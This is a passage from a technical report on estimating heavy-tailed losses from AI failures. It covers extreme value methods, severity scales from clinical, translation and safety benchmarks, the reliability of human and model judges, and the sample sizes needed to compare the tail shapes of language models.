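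Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold, including some based on diagnostic plots and some on tests of fit, and found none entirely satisfactory. In most data the body of the distribution turns into the tail gradually, so no correct threshold exists. Analysts often pick one and ignore the uncertainty that the choice adds.

Belzile and Davison compared the methods on summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016. Fourteen methods based on the GPD left between 34 and 663 rainy days above the threshold and gave estimates of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24. Their estimates of the daily rainfall expected once in 100 years still agreed fairly well, ranging from 108 to 125 mm. Another 21 methods, nearly all using an estimator that assumes a power-law tail, gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm.

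The agreement among the first 14 doesn't show that they extrapolate well, because a 100-year level lies within a 139-year record. Extended to 10,000 years, the fits with the lowest and highest 100-year levels give about 210 and 400 mm. The worked example makes a similar extrapolation, from one million tasks to 100 million.

Changing the threshold cannot reveal a cause of loss that is missing from the records. If losses above $1 million come mainly from lawsuits, and no customer has sued yet, the 200 recorded losses include none caused by a lawsuit. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) describes extrapolation as requiring "an act of faith" that the mathematics of regular tails applies in practice.

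### When the estimated mean is infinite

The mean excess over the threshold, σ/(1 − ξ), grows so quickly as ξ approaches 1 that it becomes unusable before it is infinite. With a scale σ of $10,000, it is $20,000 when ξ is 0.5, $100,000 when ξ is 0.9 and $1 million when ξ is 0.99. If the estimate of ξ is 1 or more, the expected loss is infinite and can't be used to set a price.

An analyst whose estimate implies an infinite mean should first recheck the data. If few losses exceed the threshold, the estimate may be due to chance. It may also come from a recording error, such as a year's losses entered as a single loss, or from combining small and large customers whose losses have little in common. The threshold may also be too low. Even without such problems, the evidence for an infinite mean can be weak. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites a study of banks'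 operational losses in eight lines of business. Six had an estimated α below 1, and therefore an infinite mean, but only two of those estimates were significantly below 1 at the 95% level.

If the estimate passes these checks, the warning applies to the methods that use it. *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) raised this problem for banks, including its effect on diversification. Under Shevchenko's rule, extreme quantiles grow in proportion to λ^ξ. Combining two identical, independent businesses with a ξ of 1.25 doubles λ, which multiplies the extreme quantile by 2^1.25, or about 2.4. The combined business then needs more capital than the two needed separately.

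Chen and Wang argue that infinite-mean models often fit catastrophic losses better than the alternatives, and recommend statistics based on the ranking of losses, such as quantiles, whenever an infinite mean cannot be ruled out. Belzile and Davison, by contrast, write that tails with a ξ of even 0.5 rarely arise in applications. Their example is rainfall, while Chen and Wang draw on nuclear accidents, cyber losses and fraud. The losses caused by AI agents seem closer to the second group, though this judgment rests on analogy rather than an estimate.

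### Harm with a remote upper limit

One objection to infinite-mean models is that real harm has an upper limit, so its mean must be finite. *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016) gives the example of a bank worth $10 billion. An infinite-mean model assigns some probability to a loss of $15 billion, but for the bank that is no worse than losing $10 billion, since either would ruin it.

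However, the limit does not make the observed tail look any lighter. Most of the bank's losses are below $10,000, and its records may never include one of $1 billion. Over the range the records cover, a tail that stops at $10 billion is practically indistinguishable from one that never stops. An analyst who fits a GPD could well find a ξ above 1, even though in theory a variable with an upper limit cannot have a positive ξ.

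Cirillo and Taleb's solution is to stretch the scale of losses so that the limit moves to infinity. If L is the smallest loss considered and H is the upper limit, each loss Y becomes

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

With H at $10 billion and L close to zero, a loss of $10 million becomes $10.005 million, one of $1 billion becomes $1.05 billion, and one of $9 billion becomes $23 billion. Ordinary losses hardly change, so the analyst can fit a GPD to the transformed losses as usual, then reverse the transformation to get a finite mean for the original losses. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, call this the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data.

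*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) applies the method to 565 armed conflicts of the past 2,000 years. Deaths in a war cannot exceed the world's population, and no conflict in the data killed more than 19% of it, but the raw figures suggest an infinite mean. The shadow mean was at least 1.5 times the average death toll of the recorded conflicts. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same transformation to pandemic deaths.

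The transformation cannot supply H, and the answer depends on it. Suppose that the agent's losses above $10,000 had a ξ of 1.25, with the scale still at $10,000. Taleb and Cirillo's formula then gives the following mean for a loss above the threshold:

| Largest possible loss | Mean loss above $10,000 |
|---|---|
| $10 million | $123,000 |
| $100 million | $212,000 |
| $1 billion | $354,000 |

The expected loss depends more on where the tail ends than on how it ends. Capping every loss at $1 billion gives an expected loss of $388,000, only about 10% more than the smooth version. Chen and Wang warn that imposing bounds can produce "varying or even misleading results", and here the expected loss almost triples between the first row and the last, although the data are the same.

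For a company's own losses, the limit H could be the company's total value. Cirillo and Taleb deliberately leave out losses that spread from a bank to others. A small firm's agent could do more damage to customers than the firm is worth, so a limit based on the firm's value would be too low for anyone except its shareholders.

### Bounds that assume only a general shape

Lam and Mottet assume only that the probability density is convex beyond some point a, rather than choosing a formula for the tail. Convex here means that the density falls steeply at first and then ever more gently, as it does in the tails of all the common distributions. They use the data around a, where observations are still plentiful, to estimate the height and slope of the density and the share of losses beyond a. They then search all convex tails consistent with these three numbers for the one that gives the worst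 result.

Lam and Mottet prove that this search only needs to cover tails made of at most three straight segments. If the tail is convex and the three inputs have a joint 95% confidence range, the resulting bound holds with at least 95% confidence.

They tried the method on 2,156 Danish fire losses of more than one million kroner each. A reinsurer wanted to know its average payment per loss if it covered the part of each loss between 50 and 200 million kroner. Only seven losses were above 50 million. The GPD gave a 95% interval of −0.03 to 0.23 million kroner. The worst-case bound was 1.99 million, nearly nine times the top of that interval.

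The wider bound was more reliable in simulations. Lam and Mottet drew 100 samples of 200 values from a lognormal distribution and estimated the chance of a value falling in each of several ranges beyond most of the data. The GPD's nominal 95% intervals contained the true probability only 37% to 62% of the time. The worst-case bounds held in 94% to 100% of samples, but they averaged about five times the true probability for the nearest range and 660 times for the farthest.

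The test put the GPD at a disadvantage. Its threshold left only about 24 values per sample, and the intervals were symmetric, although errors in extreme estimates are usually skewed. The symmetry also explains why the fire interval has a negative lower end, even though the payment cannot be negative. Better intervals might have contained the true value more often, but a company with two dozen large losses would still face much the same uncertainty.

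The worst-case bound on the chance of exceeding a very large amount can be almost useless. Suppose the density in the worked example has the same height and slope at $10,000 as the fitted GPD. A convex density cannot fall below its tangent line at that point, and the triangle under the line accounts for one third of the losses above $10,000. The other two thirds could be arbitrarily large. In 100 million tasks, the bound allows about 13,000 losses above $2.8 million, while the GPD predicts one. Starting the tail at $50,000 reduces the 13,000 to about 1,500, but leaves fewer losses for estimating the height and slope.

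The worst-case bound on an expected loss is infinite when the loss has no cap, because convexity alone allows a small probability of an arbitrarily large loss. An insurer whose policy has a limit can still get a finite bound on its average payment, as in the Danish example. Lam and Mottet recommend the GPD to users who need only the order of magnitude, and the worst-case bound to those who want a guarantee and can accept one that is far too cautious.

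## Scoring the severity of an output

Extreme value theory starts from a list of losses. No such list exists for most language model failures, so researchers score the severity of outputs instead, usually by having a person or another model read and rate each one. An insurer could use these scores in place of losses only after establishing what they measure and how much harm increases from one score to the next.

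### One output, three kinds of severity

Researchers use "severity" to mean how bad an output is in itself, how bad its consequences could be, or the loss that actually followed. Suppose a chatbot recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and an overdose costs $50,000 to treat.

| Who sees the dose | Severity score | Chance that someone takes it | Average loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
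| Nobody (an automated test) | Highest | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| A pharmacist | Highest | 1% | $500 | $0 or $50,000 |
| A patient at home | Highest | 50% | $25,000 | $0 or $50,000 |

The score is the same in every row because it depends only on the output. The average loss depends on the setting as well, and the actual loss also depends on chance. A hospital pharmacy and a consumer app could run the same model, get the same distribution of scores, and need very different loss distributions.

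The severity of an output also depends on the user's circumstances. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had a model judge rate its safety from 1 to 7. Without any information about the user, the judge rated the answers about 5 ("safe"). When given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone isolated, ill and in debt, it rated the same answers about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Ratings for users with low vulnerability stayed at 5 or 6. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human raters, and they trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

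Some scales combine severity and likelihood in one number. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical evaluation, has raters score the "extent and likelihood" of harm on a single scale from 1 to 5. OpenAI's four-level scale in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) gives its top grade when the worst case is severe or when moderate harm is very likely. An analyst can't use such grades in a compound loss model because they already reflect, to an unknown degree, the chance that a failure leads to harm. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, physicians graded severity and likelihood separately for 11 cases in which a model's advice contained errors. They judged harm highly likely in only one case, but severe harm or death possible in two.

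### What arithmetic a scale allows

Losses in dollars can be added and averaged, but grades such as mild, moderate and severe only rank failures. A ranking is enough to find the share of failures graded severe, or the grade that only one failure in 100 exceeds. To calculate a mean or a TVaR, someone also has to decide how many mild failures equal one severe failure.

Translation researchers have been open about how they chose severity weights. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, annotators mark each error in a translation and give it a category and a severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) gave most minor errors a weight of 1, minor punctuation errors 0.1, major errors 5, and passages too garbled to analyze 25. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best combination of stable system rankings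 and the ability to tell systems apart. They left out the "critical" grade that many versions of MQM include because they expected annotators to disagree about where it starts.

The choice of weights can reverse a comparison. If a minor error has a weight of 1 and a major error has a weight of 5, a translation with six minor errors scores worse than one with a single major error. It scores better if the major error has the MQM standard's recommended weight of 10. The EU's Directorate-General for Translation keeps the critical grade, and its *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024) sets multipliers of 50 for minor errors, 150 for major errors and 1,500 for critical errors.

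Clinical grades raise the same problem. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses five classes from the World Health Organization (WHO), running from no harm to death. The classes are clearly ordered, but we can't tell from the order how many moderate injuries are as bad as one death. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, weight mild, moderate and severe harm 1:8:24. Like Freitag and colleagues, they searched for weights that kept the ranking of models stable. That is a sensible way to build a leaderboard, but a stable ranking is not evidence that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one.

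The *FUSE* (2026) benchmark scores the harmfulness of answers to dangerous requests, giving up to 25 points each for completeness, ease of implementation, accessibility of the required resources, and going beyond public knowledge. Because these points are added together, a complete and original plan that nobody could carry out may score as high as a crude one that anybody could.

| Scale | Source of the numbers | Ranks failures | Supports sums and means |
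|---|---|---|---|
| MQM error weights | Chosen for stable rankings of systems | Yes | Only if the user accepts the weights |
| Clinical harm grades | Order defined by experts, weights added later | Yes | Only if the user accepts the weights |
| Harmfulness scores | Points from a judge, added across parts | Roughly | No |
| Money | Bills, claims and settlements | Yes | Yes |

Money is also an imperfect measure of severity. Someone must assign a monetary value to a death or a ruined reputation before counting it, and courts in different countries assign very different values.

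### What clinical studies have graded

Medicine has the most developed severity grades for model outputs. Wu and colleagues built 100 cases from real requests that primary care doctors sent to specialists for advice, plus ten variants of each case. A group of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting an antibiotic, with three ratings per action. On the nine-point scale, 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, 1 means that taking it could cause severe harm, and the middle is neutral.

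Following a model's recommendations could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so grading only what a model wrote would have missed most of them. The researchers warn that their grader was strict about actions an answer implied but didn't state, and that the percentages are not rates of injury in real clinics.

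Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, meaning content that no source supports, but only 65 (13.0%) contained something that could change a patient's treatment. Most of the other hallucinated answers had untraceable citations. The models' hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, and their rates of clinically important errors from 10% to 16%. With 100 questions, the study had little power to detect differences between models in clinically important errors, so the narrower range doesn't show that the models were equally safe.

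Allaf and Ozcan set the boundary of the clinical tier themselves. Under six alternative boundaries, hallucinations were between 2.1 and 7.9 times as common as clinically important errors. The grade also depended largely on the question. Forty-five questions mentioned something that does not exist, and an answer that elaborated on an invented treatment protocol went into the clinical tier, while one that elaborated on an invented study did not.

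In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), four chatbots each answered 222 questions of the kind patients ask, and physicians assessed the 888 answers. Depending on the chatbot, they found problems in 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers and judged 5% to 13% unsafe.

Even when a model makes few errors, a large share of them can be harmful. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, human evaluators read 50 dialogues per model. OpenAI's o3 made 17 errors, 11 of them harmful (65%), while Mistral Large made 114, 37 of them harmful (32%). An o3 error was more likely to be harmful, but a patient would still have encountered about three times as many harmful errors with Mistral Large. With only 17 errors, the 95% confidence interval for o3's harmful share runs from about 41% to 83%. Severity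 gets harder to estimate as models improve because there are fewer errors to score.

Two other studies averaged their grades. *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians* compared readings of acid–base disorders in intensive care. The mean harm score per case was 0.184 for ChatGPT and 0.064 for the physicians. The weights were set in advance and penalized false reassurance most. The median was zero for both, so a minority of cases produced the whole difference, and its size depends on the weights given to those cases. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports average severities of 0.61 and 0.53 per error for two note-taking systems. These similar averages leave out how many errors each system made, which was about 32 per case for the first and about 20 for the second.

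### How the score-to-harm map sets the tail

Suppose that the share of failures scoring above m is

P(score > m) = 10^(−bm).

Here b is the *severity slope*. If b is 1, each extra point on the scale makes failures ten times rarer. Suppose also that a failure with score m does 10^(km) times as much harm as a failure with score zero. If k is 1, each extra point makes the harm ten times larger.

Harm then exceeds x when the score exceeds (log₁₀ x)/k. Substituting this for m gives

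P(harm > x) = 10^(−b × (log₁₀ x)/k) = x^(−b/k).

This is a Pareto tail with exponent α = b/k, so the tail index is

ξ = k/b.

The scores have an exponential tail, with a tail index of zero, so the power law comes entirely from converting scores to harm. Mean harm is finite only if k is smaller than b, that is, if failures become rarer faster than they become more harmful.

| b | k | ξ | Mean harm | Mean harm if the scale stops at 4 |
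|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.67 | Infinite | 98 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.83 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

These slopes are realistic, since Wang's estimates of b range from 0.57 to 1.31 with model judges and a nine-level scale from 0 to 4. The first two rows describe the same scores, but the mean harm is infinite if each point multiplies harm by ten, and only six times the harm of the mildest failure if each point multiplies it by about three (k = 0.5). Collecting more scores can't show which multiplier is right, because the scores contain no information about k.

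A scale with a maximum makes the mean finite, as the last column shows, but when b is small and k is large, the mean depends on where the scale ends. Extending the scale in the first row from 4 to 5 would raise the mean from 98 to about 250. An uncertain upper limit on losses causes the same difficulty.

Harm could grow in proportion to the score rather than exponentially, in which case its tail would be exponential and ξ would be zero. Anyone who averages raw scores implicitly assumes proportional harm, because a failure that scores 4 then counts four times as much as one that scores 1.

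The published weights also imply values of k. The MQM weights of 1, 5 and 25 multiply by five at each step, so k is 0.70 per grade. For the weights of Wu and colleagues, k is 0.90 from mild to moderate and 0.48 from moderate to severe. For the EU multipliers, it is 0.48 and then 1.0. If failures became four times rarer with each grade (b = 0.6), these values would put ξ between 0.8 and 1.7. The grades of different scales are not equally wide, so b would also differ between scales. Still, the designers picked these weights for convenience or stable rankings, and the resulting values of ξ include some that give a finite mean and some that give an infinite one.

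Seismologists faced the same problem and were able to measure k. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step in magnitude, so the severity slope b is close to 1. Seismologists can calculate the energy an earthquake radiates from recordings of ground motion, and it grows by a factor of about 32 per step, so k is 1.5. The tail index for energy is b/k, or about 0.67. Magnitude 8 earthquakes are a tenth as common as magnitude 7 earthquakes, yet together they release about three times as much energy. The total stays finite only because faults have a limited size.

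Even for earthquakes, the energy released doesn't determine the loss. A magnitude 8 earthquake under an empty ocean may damage nothing, while a magnitude 6 earthquake under a city with weak buildings can kill thousands. To estimate k for model outputs, an analyst would need both severity scores and realized losses for the same failures, across a wide range of scores, and would have to repeat the estimate for each setting. Clinical grades alone aren't enough to estimate k. Allaf and Ozcan point out that no clinician acted on the answers in their study and no patient was exposed to them.

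Losses also vary among outputs with the same score. The overdose in the first example costs either nothing or $50,000. If the spread at each score is wide enough, the worst losses may come from failures with middling scores, and a curve that assigns one loss to each score would miss them.

### Human and model judges

Severity scores are estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 25 students and four models rate image descriptions from 0 to 100. Each description contained one error about a person's age, gender, clothing color or clothing type. The students considered gender errors worst, followed by color, age and clothing type. Three of the models ranked color errors third, behind age errors. Only ByteDance's Doubao reproduced the students' order, but most of the differences between its scores for the error types were not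 statistically significant.

All four models used a narrower range of scores than the students. When the raters saw only text, the students' average scores for the mildest and worst types of error were 34 points apart, and the models' were 17 to 25 points apart. Human scores also varied with the experiment. Seeing the picture made the students harsher on errors of color and clothing type, and an earlier experiment with a similar design had found color errors worst.

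Wang compared model judges with human raters at scoring the severity of factual errors. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37 for a single model judge and 0.66 for a single human rater. Averaging two model judges raised it to 0.55, and averaging three humans raised it to 0.85. An audit found that 33.5% of the model judges' scores of 2.0 were too high, compared with 13.7% of the humans'. Even so, the two groups' rankings of 15 models by severity slope had a correlation of 0.89. Errors on single answers partly cancel when models are compared. The choice of scale affected the ranking more. Merging the nine levels into five produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original.

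Agreement can be even lower. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a finding by Nasser that each model judge was consistent with itself, but agreement between different judges on absolute scores was about 0.04, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

Wu and colleagues report agreement that looks much better, but on a narrower task. Their automated grader only had to decide whether an answer contained a given action, because physicians had already decided how harmful each action was. The grader matched physicians with a kappa of 0.80, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, and physicians matched one another with 0.78. Splitting the work this way is probably the most reliable use of a model judge, but experts must list the possible failures in advance.

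The worst failures are the hardest to grade consistently. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a model judge and clinicians rated chatbots' replies to users at risk of suicide. Out of 1,350 pairs of ratings, only the clinician gave the top grade, "high potential for harm", in 61, and only the judge gave it in 53. The judge therefore gave almost the right number of top grades, but gave many of them to the wrong replies. The study's model judges each matched between 77% and 85% of the clinicians' top grades.

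Human annotators miss failures too. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) had raters revise earlier markings of translation errors. They changed their own markings least, other people's more, and those of automatic systems most. The second pass seems to have helped mainly by finding errors that the first had missed. Expertise also matters. Freitag and colleagues found that a human translation ranked last of ten in the standard ratings but third when professional translators marked individual errors.

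### How judging errors distort the tail

Suppose that a judge is right on average, but that its scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation s of half a point. More failures lie just below any high mark than above it, so more of them get pushed up past the mark than down. Far enough into an exponential tail, noise multiplies the number of scores above the mark by

e^((b × s × ln 10)²/2).

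The false increase is a factor of 2.6 when b is 1.2, but only 1.3 when b is 0.6. The slope far out in the tail does not change, but the two models look more alike than they are because the model with fewer severe failures gets the larger increase.

Converting the scores to harm adds another error. With k = 1, a half-point difference in score corresponds to a factor of 3.2 in harm, so overestimates add more harm than underestimates subtract. The noise therefore multiplies the estimated mean harm by about 1.9, provided that the mean is finite, even though the judge is unbiased on the scoring scale.

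Rare but gross mistakes by the judge do more damage. Suppose that one failure in 1,000 deserves the top grade, and that the judge gives it to all of these but also to one in 200 of the others. About five out of six top grades are then wrong, and a tail fitted to them mostly reflects the judge's errors.

Compression has the opposite effect. If a judge shrinks every score to three quarters of its true value, a true slope of 0.9 appears as 1.2. With k = 1, the estimated tail index falls from 1.11 to 0.83, so an infinite mean appears finite. A classifier that gives many of the worst outputs the maximum score hides the differences among them.

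Estimating k from the same judge's scores would cancel out the compression, because harm would grow faster per point by the same proportion. But a value of k estimated from one judge's scores is not valid for another judge, even if both rank the failures in the same order.

Cautious scoring rules can also undercount severe outputs. Wu and colleagues count an action as severe only if all three physicians call it severe, and otherwise move it down a grade. This prevents a single alarmist rater from inflating the results. But if each physician independently recognized a truly severe action 80% of the time, the rule would downgrade about half of such actions.

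### Weighting severity by the chance of execution

A harmful answer does damage only if someone acts on it. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, argue that safety tests ignore this when they treat all answers to malicious requests as equally dangerous. They define

expected harm = severity × P(execution, given the model's response).

They estimate the probability of execution from the *execution cost*, which covers the expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved. A lower cost means a higher probability. The model gpt-oss-120b graded severity and cost from 1 to 5, and people checked a sample of the cost grades.

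Chen and colleagues found that models refused difficult plans more reliably than easy ones. Among requests of medium severity, one of OpenAI's open-weight models complied with 34% of those in the lowest-cost category and none in the highest. The toxic requests in two large collections of real conversations had average costs of 1.35 and 1.13, while the average in standard safety benchmarks was about 1.5 times as high. A benchmark full of difficult plans could therefore make a model look safer than it is on the requests it mostly receives.

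This is a useful correction to severity scores that ignore the user, and the comparison of refusal rates needs only the order of the grades. The product is harder to defend because it multiplies a severity grade by a likelihood derived from another grade, without evidence that a severity of 5 is five times as bad as a severity of 1. If the top grade means a catastrophe and the bottom one a minor nuisance, the true ratio could be in the millions. The product could then rank a more likely nuisance above a catastrophe that should matter far more. Kaplan and Garrick objected to equating unlike risks in this way.

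Execution cost is also a poor substitute for probability, because a high cost may stop a lone amateur but not a well-funded group. The number of people who make a request matters too, but it belongs in the frequency part of a loss model. Turning a cost grade into a probability would require data on observed attempts, and there are very few of these for the most severe plans.

The grades describe the request more than the response. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared human severity labels for prompts and for the answers to them. It found that 61% of the answers were less severe than the prompt, 36% were equally severe and 3% were more severe. A detailed answer can also make a harmful act easier to carry out, which is the danger many safety teams worry about. A difficulty rating fixed in advance cannot reflect that change.

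Because gpt-oss-120b assigns both grades, it may get both the severity and the cost wrong if it misreads a request, and multiplying the grades compounds the errors. The severity grades also vary little, with averages between 2.2 and 2.4 on four benchmarks and standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.6, so the data contain few of the catastrophic requests for which the weighting would matter most.

*FUSE* reports the expected harm per request along with the two quantities used to calculate it, the average severity of compliant answers and the share of requests that do not get one. Its main figure counts a request that gets no reply as harmless. A second figure assigns such requests the average severity of compliant answers, on the assumption that a missing reply may come from a technical failure or an outside filter rather than a refusal by the model. A reader who disagrees with the severity scale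 or the treatment of missing replies can change that part and recalculate the rest.

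## Testing whether a severity tail is heavy

Before extrapolating from a list of losses or severity scores, an analyst has to decide what kind of tail it has. Statisticians have several plots and tests for this, but they all depend on the few largest values, and most can make a light tail look heavy.

### Plots

A *log-log exceedance plot* shows the share of losses above each amount, with both axes on logarithmic scales. A Pareto tail gives a straight line with slope −α, and an exponential tail bends downward increasingly steeply. The difference is hard to see in small samples. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) plots 100 values drawn from each of a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three plots look roughly straight.

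Measuring the slope can add further error. Clauset and colleagues also generated 10,000 values from a power law with α = 1.5 and fitted a straight line to their histogram on logarithmic axes. The estimate of α was 0.39 with bins of equal width and 0.19 with bins that widened toward the tail. (The exponents in their paper are higher by one because they are for the density.) Both estimates imply an infinite mean, although the true mean is finite, and the calculated margins of error did not reveal the problem. Lines fitted to the exceedance curve gave much closer estimates, 1.48 and 1.49.

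A *mean excess plot* shows how far, on average, the losses above each threshold exceed it. If the tail follows a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) with ξ below 1, the plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). For system A, the mean excess stays at $100. For system B, it rises by $1 for every $1 increase in the threshold. The line falls if the tail has an upper limit. The plot also rises for a lognormal tail, whose ξ is zero, so a rising plot suggests a heavy tail but not necessarily a power law. The right-hand end is unreliable because each point there averages only a few losses. If ξ is 1 or more, the true mean excess is infinite and the height of the whole plot depends on chance.

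A *quantile plot* sets the observed losses against the values that a reference distribution would give at the same ranks. If the reference is exponential, a heavy tail curves upward. Many analysts use a normal reference instead, but then an exponential tail curves upward too, so the curve shows only that the tail is heavier than normal. With either reference, the last few points scatter widely even when the reference is correct.

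### The Hill estimator

The *Hill estimator* gives a number for ξ. It takes the k losses above a threshold u and averages the logarithms of their ratios to it:

ξ̂ = (1/k) × (ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)).

The Hill estimator's standard error is about ξ/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold u. With 200 such losses and a ξ of 0.5, that is 0.035, compared with 0.11 for a GPD fit. The extra precision comes from assuming that the losses follow an exact power law above u. The estimate is also always positive, so a single value cannot show that the tail is light.

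A *Hill plot* therefore shows the estimate at many thresholds. The estimate should level off for a power law and sink toward zero for a light tail. The table gives the values that the estimator approaches in very large samples from systems A and B and from a lognormal distribution in which the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 2.

| Losses used | System A (true ξ = 0) | System B (true ξ = 0.5) | Lognormal (true ξ = 0) |
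|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 10% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Largest 1% | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Largest 0.1% | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

System A's estimate is still well above zero at the highest threshold. The lognormal estimate is close to system B's there and will keep falling as the threshold rises, but very slowly. In a sample of 10,000 losses, the largest 0.1% are only ten losses, and the standard error is about 0.17, which is too large to tell the lognormal from system B.

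Severity grades come in steps, such as the nine levels in Wang's study, so estimating α from them requires the formula for discrete data. When Clauset and colleagues applied the continuous formula to whole-number data with a true α of 1.5, it gave 3.46, while the discrete formula gave 1.49.

### Threshold stability, goodness of fit and rival distributions

A GPD fit should give the same ξ and the same *modified scale*, σ − ξu, at every high enough threshold u. *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (2011) describes the usual rule of picking the lowest threshold above which both numbers are roughly constant. Because neighboring thresholds share most of their data, a short range of stable estimates is weak evidence, and an analyst who looks at enough thresholds will probably find one.

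A *goodness-of-fit test* measures how far the data lie from the fitted curve. Clauset and colleagues use the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. They then simulate a few thousand data sets from the fitted power law, fit a new power law to each one, and count how many have a larger gap than the real data. If 10% or fewer do, they reject the power law. Each simulated data set needs its own fit because a curve always lies closest to the data used to fit it. A pass means only that the data are consistent with a power law. With 100 values or fewer, the lognormal and exponential samples usually also passed.

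The *likelihood ratio test* compares how probable the data are under the power law and under a specific alternative. Natural alternatives are the lognormal and the stretched exponential, for which the chance of a loss above x is e^(−λx^β). If β is below 1, both alternatives have heavy tails and a ξ of zero. The raw ratio often favors the wrong distribution in samples of moderate size. Clauset and colleagues therefore also test whether the log ratio differs from zero by more than chance would explain, and call the result undecided if it does not. In their simulations, this reduced wrong classifications to a few in a thousand.

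Even when the test can't distinguish a lognormal from a Pareto tail, the choice between them affects extrapolation. A Pareto tail can be set to give the same losses as the lognormal distribution from the table at two points, the loss that one failure in 100 exceeds and the loss that one in 1,000 exceeds. For the loss that one in a million exceeds, the Pareto figure is then 3.5 times the lognormal figure.

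### Five gates for comparing language models

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Luca Zhou applied these methods to language models. Zhou asked whether two models with the same mean severity and the same average severity in the worst 10% of outputs (TVaR) could still have different tail indices (ξ). If so, ξ would contain information that the mean and TVaR miss.

The study used four models with downloadable weights: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. Each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead to offensive continuations. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, scored each completion from 0 to 1.

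Zhou set the rules before the 30,000-prompt runs. A pair of models had to pass five gates:

1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in means lies entirely within a set tolerance.
2. The same is true of the difference in TVaR.
3. Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. The Anderson–Darling test, a goodness-of-fit test that gives extra weight to the tails, does not reject a GPD for either model.
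5. Neither model's ξ changes by 0.05 or more when the threshold moves up or down by two percentage points, for example from the 95% quantile to the 93% or 97% quantile.

For a pair that passed, Zhou would report a difference only if the confidence intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10. A pair passes the first two gates only with positive evidence that the models are alike. A test that finds no difference does not provide that evidence, because with a small enough sample it would miss almost any difference.

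### How many outputs a comparison needs

The sample size follows from the standard error of ξ in a GPD fit, (1 + ξ)/√k. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of (1 + ξ) × √(2/k) if both models have k exceedances and a similar ξ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, Δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for k gives

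k ≥ 2 × 2.80² × (1 + ξ)²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × (1 + ξ)²/Δ².

With ξ near zero and Δ = 0.10, each model needs about 1,570 exceedances. If the threshold is the 95% quantile, only one output in 20 exceeds it, so each model needs about 31,400 prompts. The first three columns of the table are Zhou's figures, and the last is calculated with the same formula for a heavier tail.

| Difference in ξ | Exceedances per model (ξ near 0) | Prompts per model | Exceedances per model (ξ near 0.5) |
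|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 14,100 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 | 7,200 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 3,500 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 880 |

These numbers assume that every output gets a severity score, as with a toxicity classifier. An analyst who studies only the severity of failures needs 31,400 failures. If a model fails on 2% of queries, collecting them takes about 1.6 million queries, and someone has to score every failure.

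Even this is a minimum, because Zhou's rule is stricter than the test behind the formula. The rule requires confidence intervals that don't overlap and an estimated difference above 0.10. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances, it detected a true difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time, but a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. The second rate is lower because the true difference equals the cutoff, so roughly half of the estimates fall below it by chance.

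### Three false positives

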